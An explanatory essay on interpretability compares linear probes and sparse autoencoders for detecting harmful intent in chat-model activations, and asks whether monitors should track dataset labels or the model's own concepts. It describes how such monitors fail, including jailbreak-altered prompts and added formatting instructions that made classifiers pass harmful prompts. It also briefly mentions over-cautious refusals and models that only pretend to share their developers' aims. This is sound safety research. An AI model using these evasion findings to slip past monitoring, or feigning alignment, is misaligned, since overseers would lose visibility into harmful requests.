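# The model's own concepts or the dataset's labels: what interpretability should target

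## What does it mean to look for a concept inside a model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers through many layers, and predicts the next word. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows, so no line of its code separates dangerous requests from safe ones. If the network makes that distinction, researchers have to look for it in the numbers.

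Much of this work is a search for concepts. A researcher picks a property, such as harmful intent, and tests whether the network represents it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that keeps its identity across contexts, and notes that it need not have a natural human description. A network may therefore sort its inputs in a way that is close to a human category but doesn't match it exactly.

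Developers train chat models to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three such models on requests including "how to kill the lights in my room?" A good model explains how to switch the lights off, but an over-cautious one may refuse, apparently because of the word "kill".

### Activations and directions

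The model first splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In the transformer, the standard design for chat models, each layer calculates an update from the current list and adds it to that list. The list at layer 20 is the sum of the token's starting values and the updates from the first 20 layers. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the last word of the request can reflect the whole request.

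A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, where *d* can be several thousand in moderately sized models. A direction in that space is also a list of *d* numbers, *w*. Multiplying the activations *h* by *w* entry by entry and adding up the products gives the dot product *w · h*, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction, scaled by the length of *w*. Researchers mostly work with directions because individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that a single neuron often responds to a mix of seemingly unrelated inputs, which no short description covers.

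The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract averages. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's request, once for a set of harmful requests and once for a set of harmless ones, and took the difference of the two means:

$$w = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

A request whose activations lie far along *w* resembles the harmful set more than the harmless one. Researchers have not settled whether every concept has such a direction. Barez and colleagues regard the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

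### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Its makers start with a set of requests, each of which carries a label, here "harmful" or "harmless". They run the requests through the model, save the activations, and fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the following number comes out close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the harmless ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

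This is logistic regression with activations as its input. If *w · h + b* equals 0, the probe gives a probability of 0.5 that the request is harmful; if it equals 2, the probability is about 0.88. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) trained probes of this type on activations from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one of its datasets, experts labelled 2,610 passages by hand for categories such as harassment and violence.

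The probe is kept this simple because a large classifier could compute the label itself from other information in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the common view that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, whereas a more complex one may infer features the model does not use. The first half of that view has held up less well than the second, because a linear probe can also succeed on information that plays no part in the output, such as a leftover from an earlier step that no later layer uses. A successful probe shows that the information is decodable, meaning that someone can read it from the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use.

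### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and the training process learns the dictionary as well as the rewriting. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a longer list *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*. In the form that appears in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with the symbols changed to match those above, the two steps are:

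$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Each entry of *z* is a latent. It has its own direction in activation space, which is one column of the matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub>, and its value sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. For the request about the lights, three latents might be active, with all the others at zero: one for questions about how to do something, one for household objects, and one for words about killing. The decoder would multiply each of the three directions by its latent's value and add the results to approximate the original activations.

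Training adjusts both halves to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Counting the active latents would express the goal better, but a count changes in jumps, so it can't guide training that works by small adjustments. Barez and colleagues explain that designers usually also fix the length of every direction in the dictionary, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its latents and lengthening the directions to compensate, without setting any of the latents to zero.

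Some versions replace the penalty with a hard limit. Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents and let only the 64 largest be active on each token. Accurate reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary matches the parts from which the activations were built. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on synthetic data whose true parts were known, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of those parts while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

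The latents have no names after training. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for this kind of analysis, treats naming as a separate step after the dictionary is learned. Usually someone collects the texts on which a latent is most active and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf give "legal clauses" as an example of such a description. These names are guesses, and often poor ones. In an early project, Bills and colleagues used the same procedure on 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, then checked how well each description predicted when the neuron would be active. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or better on a scale from 0 to 1.

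Probes and SAEs differ most in where their targets come from. A person has to choose a probe's target. If the dataset's makers decide that violent fiction counts as harmful and relabel their examples, the same training on the same activations yields a different probe, although the model hasn't changed. Relabelling doesn't affect an SAE, because it is trained without labels. Feldhus and Kopf point out that methods with a fixed list of concepts may miss representations that the model has developed for itself. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to list, but its training doesn't guarantee a latent for the category a safety team needs.

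### How researchers test what they have found

A probe can score well by relying on a spurious correlation in its data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent. One of the latents that best separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones appeared to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless examples were questions, but all of the harmful ones were instructions. A probe trained on such data could learn to detect the punctuation instead of the intent, and more examples from the same sources would not expose the mistake.

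Researchers try to catch this with out-of-distribution (OOD) testing, in which they train a probe on one kind of data and test it on another. If the probe has found a pattern that goes with the property, rather than an accident of the training set, it should still work on the new data. Tillman and Mossing, for instance, tested whether their probes carried over between English and other languages, and between conversations and other text.

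The usual metric in these tests is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on order, it does not show where to set the threshold for flagging a request, and a probe with a perfect AUROC can still misclassify requests if the threshold is wrong.

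None of this shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers use interventions, changing the activations and observing the output. They can add a direction, replacing *h* with *h + αw* for some strength *α*, remove one by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *w*, or copy activations from one request into the processing of another. If the output shifts in the expected way, the information is used as well as decodable.

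For example, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and added a question whose correct answer was no, such as whether the prompt could cause harm. When they pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, the models tended to answer yes instead. They had also extracted a refusal direction at the end of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that follow the user's words. When they pushed along that direction, the models still answered no. If both directions stood for the same thing, the two interventions should have moved the answer the same way.

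### Four things that "harmful intent" can name

The target of an interpretability method is what the method is meant to recover. For the chat model, people use "harmful intent" to refer to at least four targets.

The user's actual purpose is a fact about the world that the model never observes directly. If two people send exactly the same words in the same conversation, the activations before the reply are the same for both, even if their purposes differ.

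The label is what the dataset's makers wrote down. Smith and colleagues labelled their training requests largely by source, treating those from the HarmBench collection as harmful and those from the Alpaca collection as harmless. They concede that the category may be fuzzy and may depend on the values of the labellers or of whoever sets the labellers' rules.

A model's own concept is a variable that the model computes and that affects its behavior. The variable may match the dataset's labels closely or loosely, and the model may have several such variables where people have one word.

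Refusal is a behaviour, visible in the model's reply. Smith and colleagues deliberately kept it separate from the label, so they still labelled a harmful request "harmful" even if the model complied.

Any two of these can disagree. In the table below, the word-count request comes from Smith and colleagues' data, the request for a story from an example in Tillman and Mossing, and the request about the lights from Zhao and colleagues. The other three requests are hypothetical.

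| What comes apart | Request | How |
|---|---|---|
| User's purpose and label | "Which foods are poisonous to dogs?", from someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog | The user means harm, but a labeller who sees only the words writes "harmless" |
| User's purpose and model's own concept | "How do I break into a house without a key?", from someone locked out of their own home | The user means no harm, but the model's variable may be high because burglars use similar words |
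| User's purpose and refusal | "Write a friendly note asking an old classmate for her new address", from a stalker | The user means harm, and the model writes the note |
| Label and model's own concept | "How many words are in the following text?", followed by a harmful request | The label is "harmless", but a variable that tracks dangerous subject matter would be high |
| Label and refusal | A story in which one Harry Potter character stabs another | A labeller who permits violent fiction writes "harmless", but the model refuses |
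| Model's own concept and refusal | "How to kill the lights in my room?" | The variable may be low in a model that refuses anyway |

There is direct evidence for the last row. Zhao and colleagues collected harmless requests that their models had wrongly refused, and compared their activations with the average for refused harmful requests and the average for answered harmless ones. The wrongly refused requests mostly lay closer to the harmless average at the last token of the user's words, but closer to the harmful average at the end of the whole input. Harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered showed the reverse pattern. So something in these models distinguishes harmful from harmless requests even when the replies do not. But Zhao and colleagues built their harmfulness direction from labelled examples, so their result shows that the model's variable is distinct from refusal,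 but not how closely it matches the labels, let alone what users intend.

In the online discussion of the work by Smith and colleagues, one commenter imagined a model with a concept that almost always agrees with the benchmark's labels for harmful intent, but not quite. The commenter called this concept "schmarmful intent" and argued that interpretability should target it. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, took the opposite position in an exchange with the researcher Sam Marks. He argued that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against a tool if it misses what a linear probe can find, even if the model has no such concept of its own.

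## What happened when sparse autoencoders were tested on human labels?

The objection about "schmarmful intent" was a response to an experiment that Smith and colleagues published in March 2025. Their team had put a lot of work into SAEs but could not check an SAE's dictionary directly, because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model. They looked for indirect evidence by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on a practical task, one that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious problems, such as catching a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, SAEs should already make something new possible.

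The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The test compared the usual tool for this, a dense probe, with a sparse probe. Both are linear classifiers, but the dense probe reads the full list of activations, while the sparse probe reads only a few SAE latents.

A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can pick up small accidental patterns in the training data along with the property itself, while a sparse probe uses only a handful of concepts. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of such concepts. Some would be part of its meaning, such as danger or violence, and others merely typical of it, such as the phrasing people use to get round a model's rules. They also assumed that an SAE would represent each concept with its own latent or small cluster of latents. They expected the dense probe to do at least as well on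 familiar data, since it learns from labels and an SAE doesn't, but thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar data.

### The harmful-intent experiment

The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, an open-weight chat model from Google, and the probes read its activations at layer 20, where they worked most reliably. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the team's own public collection, and had not been trained on actual conversations with the model. After some disappointing results, the team suspected that this put the SAEs at a disadvantage, so it fine-tuned them on chat data and tested both versions.

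The training prompts came from HarmBench and Alpaca. For the OOD set, the team combined a second collection of harmful requests, an internal set of chat data, and a set of prompts that sound toxic but are harmless. They then made both sets harder. They altered some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They wrapped other prompts in instructions that made them innocuous, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. The OOD set used different jailbreaks and instructions from the training set. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 OOD examples.

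A prompt kept the label "harmful" even when the model complied, so a probe that had only learned to predict refusals would misclassify every successful jailbreak.

The dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Single latents did much worse, and according to the post's summary they could not fit the training set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats brought the best single latent close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall it closed only about half of the gap.

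Smith and colleagues also tried sparse probes with 2 to 50 latents. In the summary of their post, they write that about 20 were needed to fit the training set, but in the results section they report that five or more largely closed the gap to the dense probe. In both passages, the main finding is that sparse probes were nearly perfect on new examples from the training sources and clearly worse on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

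To separate the limits of sparse probes from the errors of the SAE itself, the team also trained a dense probe on the reconstruction *ĥ* instead of the original activations *h*. This probe could use every latent at once, so a lower AUROC would suggest that the SAE had lost or distorted information. On test data from the training sources, AUROC fell by only 0.0018 with the original SAE and 0.0024 with the fine-tuned one. On the OOD data, it fell by 0.048 and 0.039. There, the probe on the original activations misranked about one harmful–harmless pair in a thousand, while the probes on the reconstructions misranked four or five in a hundred. The missing information hardly mattered on familiar prompts, presumably because other cues could replace it.

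The score of 0.999 is weaker evidence about detecting harmful intent in general than it seems. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful in an independent dataset, partly because a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. Another Google DeepMind team, which included some of Smith's colleagues, had similar problems when preparing probes for use with real customers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes for cybersecurity misuse failed to generalise to important changes in the input, including long prompts and conversations with several turns. The company deployed such probes only after the researchers had changed their design and trained them on more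 varied data. Smith and colleagues therefore showed that dense probes beat sparse ones on one particular shift in the data, but not how either would do on a harder one.

### Four explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues offered four explanations for the sparse probes' failure and guessed that several of them were true at once.

| Explanation | Where the fault would lie |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, is not a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it | In the label, or in the choice of an SAE to look for it |
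| Harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts, but the SAE learned distorted versions of them | In the SAE |
| The SAE's dictionary lacks some of the directions that make up harmful intent | In the SAE |
| The dictionary represents spurious patterns as well as it represents real ones, so a sparse probe may rely on either | In the training data and the way the probe selects its latents |

If the SAE's concepts are distorted or missing, better training might fix the problem. If the cause is spurious patterns, a person could read the descriptions of the latents and remove the irrelevant latents. The team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data before the final comparison.

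The explanation that starts from the label is harder to judge because it covers two situations. Harmful intent might be a vague category, but then it is surprising that a dense probe trained on one group of datasets worked almost perfectly on another. Or the category might be clear enough to people without being one of the model's basic concepts, as the "schmarmful" objection supposes. On Nanda's view, that would still count against SAEs.

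The test on reconstructions shows that the label can't account for the whole gap. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a dense probe on its output would lose nothing, however complicated the label was, but these SAEs did lose something. The label might still account for some of the gap. Marks argued that sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into understandable parts.

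### Tests on 113 datasets

Smith and colleagues tested one property in one model. In parallel, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no label. The labels ranged from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to subtle ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

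For each dataset, Kantamneni and Engels's team found the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five methods that used the original activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. The main results came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the team replicated the core ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

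With so many methods and datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes score highest by luck. To guard against this, the researchers imitated a practitioner's choice by picking the method that scored best on validation data, then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test score.

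The score didn't rise under ordinary conditions, when training data were scarce, or when the classes were unbalanced. Scarce data and unbalanced classes were the only two harder conditions where the researchers could use this procedure. When the validation data no longer resembled the test data, they instead compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
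|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probes were the choice for 14 of 113 datasets; the average test score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | From 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
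| Shifted data | Other languages, altered names and harder versions of the task, in 8 datasets | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

One of the shifted datasets shows how a latent can miss a label. The task was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". One latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, and its automatic description read "mentions of living rooms". When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. When they tested translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent activated most on the English and not at all on the French. It tracked an English expression rather than the meaning that the label was about. The researchers also tried removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task. This raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, much less than the shift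 had lowered it, so they concluded that spurious latents were not the main cause of the failure.

An earlier study had found that latents did better than raw activations in one test. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting prompts related to bioweapons. They trained classifiers on artificial prompts, using either latents or raw activations, and tested them on versions of such prompts in other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and other encodings. The classifier trained on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. On prompts written by people, however, raw activations did slightly better.

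Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices by Bricken and colleagues, who used a single task and a poor method for combining activations across a prompt. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues took the highest value it reached on any token, which makes sense because a high value means that the latent's concept is present somewhere in the prompt. They did the same for each entry in the list of activations, where a high value has no such meaning.

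When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest value of each latent across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the competing methods still used only the last token. When the researchers also trained a probe on the activations that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to win, write that early successes for SAEs kept disappearing once they worked harder on the alternative.

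One weakness of their set-up is that they probed every task at the same layer, which they chose because the standard methods did best there. A commenter on their post pointed out that some concepts may have a clear direction only at another layer. A dense method can partly make up for this by combining many weakly related signals, but a probe restricted to a few latents can't.

The results for wrong labels and shifted data are also less well supported than the others, because only the standard, scarce and unbalanced conditions went through the full procedure for choosing among methods. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

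The researchers compared eight kinds of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to score slightly better on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Replications and a reversal

Two studies found that SAE latents generally matched human labels less well than the original activations did, though the gaps differed greatly in size. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two for detecting deception at one layer of Gemma 2 27B. The latents scored slightly lower or about the same in most of the tests, so the SAE preserved the relevant signal without making it easier to find. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) used images. A linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 score of about 0.998, where 1 means finding every example of a class with no false alarms. The best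 combinations of latents from two types of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the classifier had more help from labels than the latents did and was scored on its own training data.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the clearest result in favour of SAEs. The company built a system to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train its probes only on artificial messages, though the probes had to work on real ones. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which found more of the personal information in real messages than any of the probes on raw activations, including those that learn how much weight to give each token.

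Goodfire was surprised by this and suggested several reasons. The move from artificial to real messages may have been a bigger shift than those in earlier studies. The probes had to classify each token, where Smith and colleagues had classified whole prompts. The SAE's dictionary was fairly small, at 32,768 latents, which may have kept it from splitting concepts too finely. Many of the messages were in Japanese, which the underlying model handles less well than English, and on English data alone the SAE probes had no advantage. Goodfire was reporting on its own work. Also, a small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another. Still, the case shows that the results of Smith and colleagues do not extend to every label and every shift.

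Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, investigated which part of an SAE causes the problem. They assumed that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. An SAE's encoder must separate them in a single step, using rules learned from its training data, and it may fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. The alternative is to keep the SAE's dictionary and solve a new optimisation problem for each input to find the few directions that best combine to reproduce the activations.

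On synthetic data with known concepts, this slower method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when the researchers gave it the true dictionary. It did not close the gap when they gave it a dictionary learned by an SAE, because many of the SAE's directions were substantially wrong and no way of reading them could make up for that. This supports the explanations that attribute distorted or missing concepts to the SAE, at least where the true concepts exist and are known.

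The same study also tested the method on real language models, using a dictionary learned from their activations. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, it was the only method without labels to beat probes on raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat one common type of SAE on all eight datasets. The theory also implies a disadvantage for linear probes. If a model had a million possible concepts and 100 were active at once, a linear method would need about 20,000 dimensions to recover them, while a nonlinear one could do so with about 920. But a probe has to predict only one label, and a linear probe was enough in the experiments with harmful prompts.

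### Latents as a check on the data

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by revealing faults in their data. They ranked the latents by how differently each behaved on harmful and harmless prompts, then looked at the texts that activated the top ones. That is how they noticed the latent for question marks. They also found other accidental formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before training the probes they reported.

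Cleaning the data also helped the dense probe. Had it been trained on the original data, it would presumably have learned to use question marks and brackets, and would have scored lower on OOD prompts where those cues no longer matched the label. Its score of 0.999 is therefore partly due to the sparse autoencoders it outperformed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that they would have noticed the question marks from linear probes alone.

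Bricken and colleagues showed how much a dense probe can depend on a pattern of this kind. One of their latents was active on instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless training prompts. They added three different formatting instructions, one at a time, to 300 harmful prompts. Both the classifier on latents and the one on raw activations labeled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. When the researchers looked for a weakness by inspecting the classifier on activations instead, they identified polite phrases of thanks, but adding these had little effect.

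Kantamneni and colleagues found that a better way of inspecting a dense probe can also reveal such patterns. In a dataset of human and AI-generated text, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI's texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it was also most active on punctuation. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels still considered latents more convenient. They suspected that inspecting a probe this way would miss a spurious pattern that was only the second or third strongest in the data.

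Sometimes the labels are wrong. CoLA is a widely used dataset of English sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences that CoLA labels grammatical but that looked ungrammatical to them. They had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority classification differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them. On the sentences where the two differed, the single latent agreed with the majority classification more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe agreed with it more often than logistic regression on activations did.

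This result is partly automatic, since a classifier that follows the labels less closely will do better wherever the labels are wrong. Across all the re-judged sentences, the three methods were about equally accurate. The judges were also language models, and may judge grammar in some of the same ways Gemma does. Even so, a test that treated CoLA's labels as correct would have counted those disagreements as errors by the latent.

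After these experiments, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. The probing results alone would not have led them to do this, but other groups had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts the negative results but disputes how broadly they apply, because in all of those tasks the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The paper argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's outputs, for which there is no label to train a linear probe on.

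## Why might the model's own concept be the better target?

The comment about "schmarmful intent" offers a bolder defence of SAEs that applies even when researchers know exactly which category they want. The commenter thought the test by Smith and colleagues was unfair because it started with a human category, whereas the appeal of SAEs is that they might find the concepts a model really uses.

The commenter argued that a linear probe is close to ideal on a clean dataset, because it is trained directly to predict the label. An SAE probe starts at a disadvantage because its latents can't contain more information than the activations, and in practice they contain less. A probe on a few latents is also far less flexible than a linear probe. The commenter's claim that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can is slightly too strong, though, because the SAE's encoder sets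 negative values to zero, which a linear probe can't do.

Smith and colleagues hoped that a short combination of latents would make up for this by generalising better. The commenter replied that it would do so only if the latents stood for roughly the same concepts the dataset's makers had in mind. Suppose the closest latent tracks schmarmful intent, which has a 0.98 correlation with the benchmark's harmful intent (a figure the commenter made up as an illustration). A sparse probe will rely on that latent because it is nearly perfect on the training data, and will then misclassify new examples where the two concepts differ. The SAE could therefore fail the test even if it described the model correctly.

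### The premises

The argument that interpretability should care about the schmarmful features has three premises:

1. A model may sort prompts by a variable that nearly matches the label but does not coincide with it.
2. Where the two differ, the model's output follows the variable.
3. The purpose of interpretability is to explain and predict what the model does.

If all three are true, interpretability should try to recover the variable, and a low score against the labels does not prove that a tool has failed.

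The first premise is empirical, and the dense probe's near-perfect score doesn't refute it. A probe can assemble a category from information in the activations even if the model never does. Smith and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that their probe might capture "a mix of tons of concepts".

The second premise needs qualifying because other variables may also affect the output, as in the over-cautious refusals that Zhao and colleagues studied.

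The third premise is a choice about what interpretability is for. Nanda rejects it, at least as a complete account.

A low score also doesn't show that the SAE found the model's concept, because an SAE full of distorted latents would score badly too.

### Honour and "schmonor"

The commenter compared the researcher to a general who has recruited troops from another country. The general wants them to fight with honour, but they have a subtly different idea of honour, which the commenter called "schmonor". Suppose that both codes forbid killing prisoners, but only the general's forbids firing on fleeing soldiers. To predict what the troops will do when the enemy retreats, the general has to know their code rather than assume that honour means the same thing to everyone.

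The commenter then conceded that if the general actually wants the troops to fight with honour, understanding schmonor is "not necessarily all that helpful".

Dataset labels are enough to judge a model's behavior, but knowing the model's own concept may help a developer change it. Suppose a general and the troops disagree about whether an order covers retreating soldiers. The general needs only the general's own standard to judge the troops after a battle. But knowing what the disagreement is about helps the general change what they do in the next one, because a single explicit order might be enough. Similarly, when a developer wants a model to refuse the right requests, the labels identify the wrong replies, and the model's own concept may explain what those replies have in common.

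### An example with 10,000 prompts

Suppose the makers of a benchmark label half of its 10,000 prompts harmful. The model's own concept of harmfulness differs from the labels on 100 prompts, 50 labeled harmful and 50 not, and the model refuses exactly the prompts its concept applies to.

| | Concept applies, model refuses | Concept does not apply, model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
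| Labelled harmless | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

To get the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, multiply the two cells where they agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Each total here is 5,000, so the divisor is 5,000 squared:

$$r = \frac{4950 \times 4950 - 50 \times 50}{5000 \times 5000} = 0.98$$

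Someone who knows the model's concept will predict refusals correctly on all 10,000 prompts, 100 more than someone who predicts from the labels. For most purposes, a difference of one percentage point would hardly matter.

Now suppose the prompts change, and the label and the concept disagree on 40% of the new ones. People often choose prompts because the two disagree on them. Those who write jailbreaks want harmful requests that the model will answer, and those who study over-cautious models collect harmless requests that it will refuse. The OOD set that Smith and colleagues used contained both types. If half the new prompts are still harmful and the disagreements are still split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, the correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.20.

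| Task | Using the label | Using the model's concept |
|---|---|---|
| Predict refusal, original prompts | 99% | 100% |
| Predict refusal, new prompts | 60% | 100% |
| Flag harm, original prompts | 100% | 99% |
| Flag harm, new prompts | 100% | 60% |

Labels are 100% accurate at flagging harm because accuracy is measured against them. A large part of the case for labels is that a monitor that read only the model's own concept would miss the harmful requests the model fails to refuse.

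The example also assumes that the model's refusals always follow its concept. If the model instead departs from the concept at random on 3% of prompts, the concept predicts 97% of replies in both sets, while the label predicts about 96% on the original prompts and 59% on the new ones. The concept's advantage on the original prompts is then less than one percentage point, too little for many experiments to detect. The argument for targeting the model's concept therefore depends mostly on prompts where the concept and the label differ.

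The commenter struggled to think of an experiment that would separate the two. They suggested that SAEs would look worse if they failed to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse after reading part of a prompt. That test would need care, because a probe trained on recorded refusals might predict them without identifying any concept.

### The same problem in other fields

Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have all had to describe categories that might differ from their own. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s, from "phonemic" and "phonetic". English speakers pronounce the *p* in "pin" with a puff of air that is missing from the *p* in "spin". A phonetician records two sounds, but English speakers treat them as one, because no two English words differ only in that puff. In Hindi, the same difference separates *pal*, "moment", from *phal*,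 "fruit". Pike extended the distinction between phonetic and phonemic descriptions to behaviour in general. An etic description uses categories that an observer can bring to any culture, and an emic description uses the distinctions that matter within one culture.

In these terms, a benchmark's label is etic and the model's own concept is emic. Predicting which sounds English speakers will treat as the same requires the English categories, which supports the commenter. But Pike saw etic description as a starting point from which an observer could work out the emic system. Labels can be a similar starting point for finding a model's concepts. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, needed labelled requests to find a harmfulness direction that they could then distinguish from refusal.

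The anthropologist Marvin Harris used "emic" and "etic" differently from Pike. For Harris, "emic" referred to the account that insiders give of themselves, which can predict their behaviour worse than an outsider's count. Farmers in the Indian state of Kerala told him that they would never shorten a calf's life, yet male calves there died at nearly twice the rate of females. The argument for studying a model's own concepts depends on Pike's meaning of "emic", the distinctions that actually guide behaviour. Asking a chat model to define harmful intent is therefore no substitute for studying its activations.

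Young children often call cats, cows and horses "dog", a habit that psychologists call overextension. To predict what such a child will say on seeing a cow, it helps to know how the child uses the word rather than how a dictionary defines it. But the child may not have a different concept. In a 1977 study, Thomson and Chapman found that children who overextended a word in their own speech sometimes chose the right picture when they heard the word. A child who has no word for a cow may use the nearest one available, so behaviour can be a poor guide to concepts.

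Animals are a closer match to models, because they can't explain themselves and experimenters train them with rewards that depend on a human label. In 1988, D'Amato and Van Sant reported that capuchin monkeys had learned to tell slides with people in them from slides without, including new ones. Their mistakes, which included treating slides of a watermelon slice and of a hyena carrying a dead flamingo as showing people, suggested that they relied partly on patches of red. The monkeys had scored well while choosing on a different basis from the label, which is what the commenter suspects models do. But a red patch is also a textbook spurious correlation, and schmarmful intent might likewise turn out to be a crude cue that explains the model's errors but hardly deserves to be called a concept of harm.

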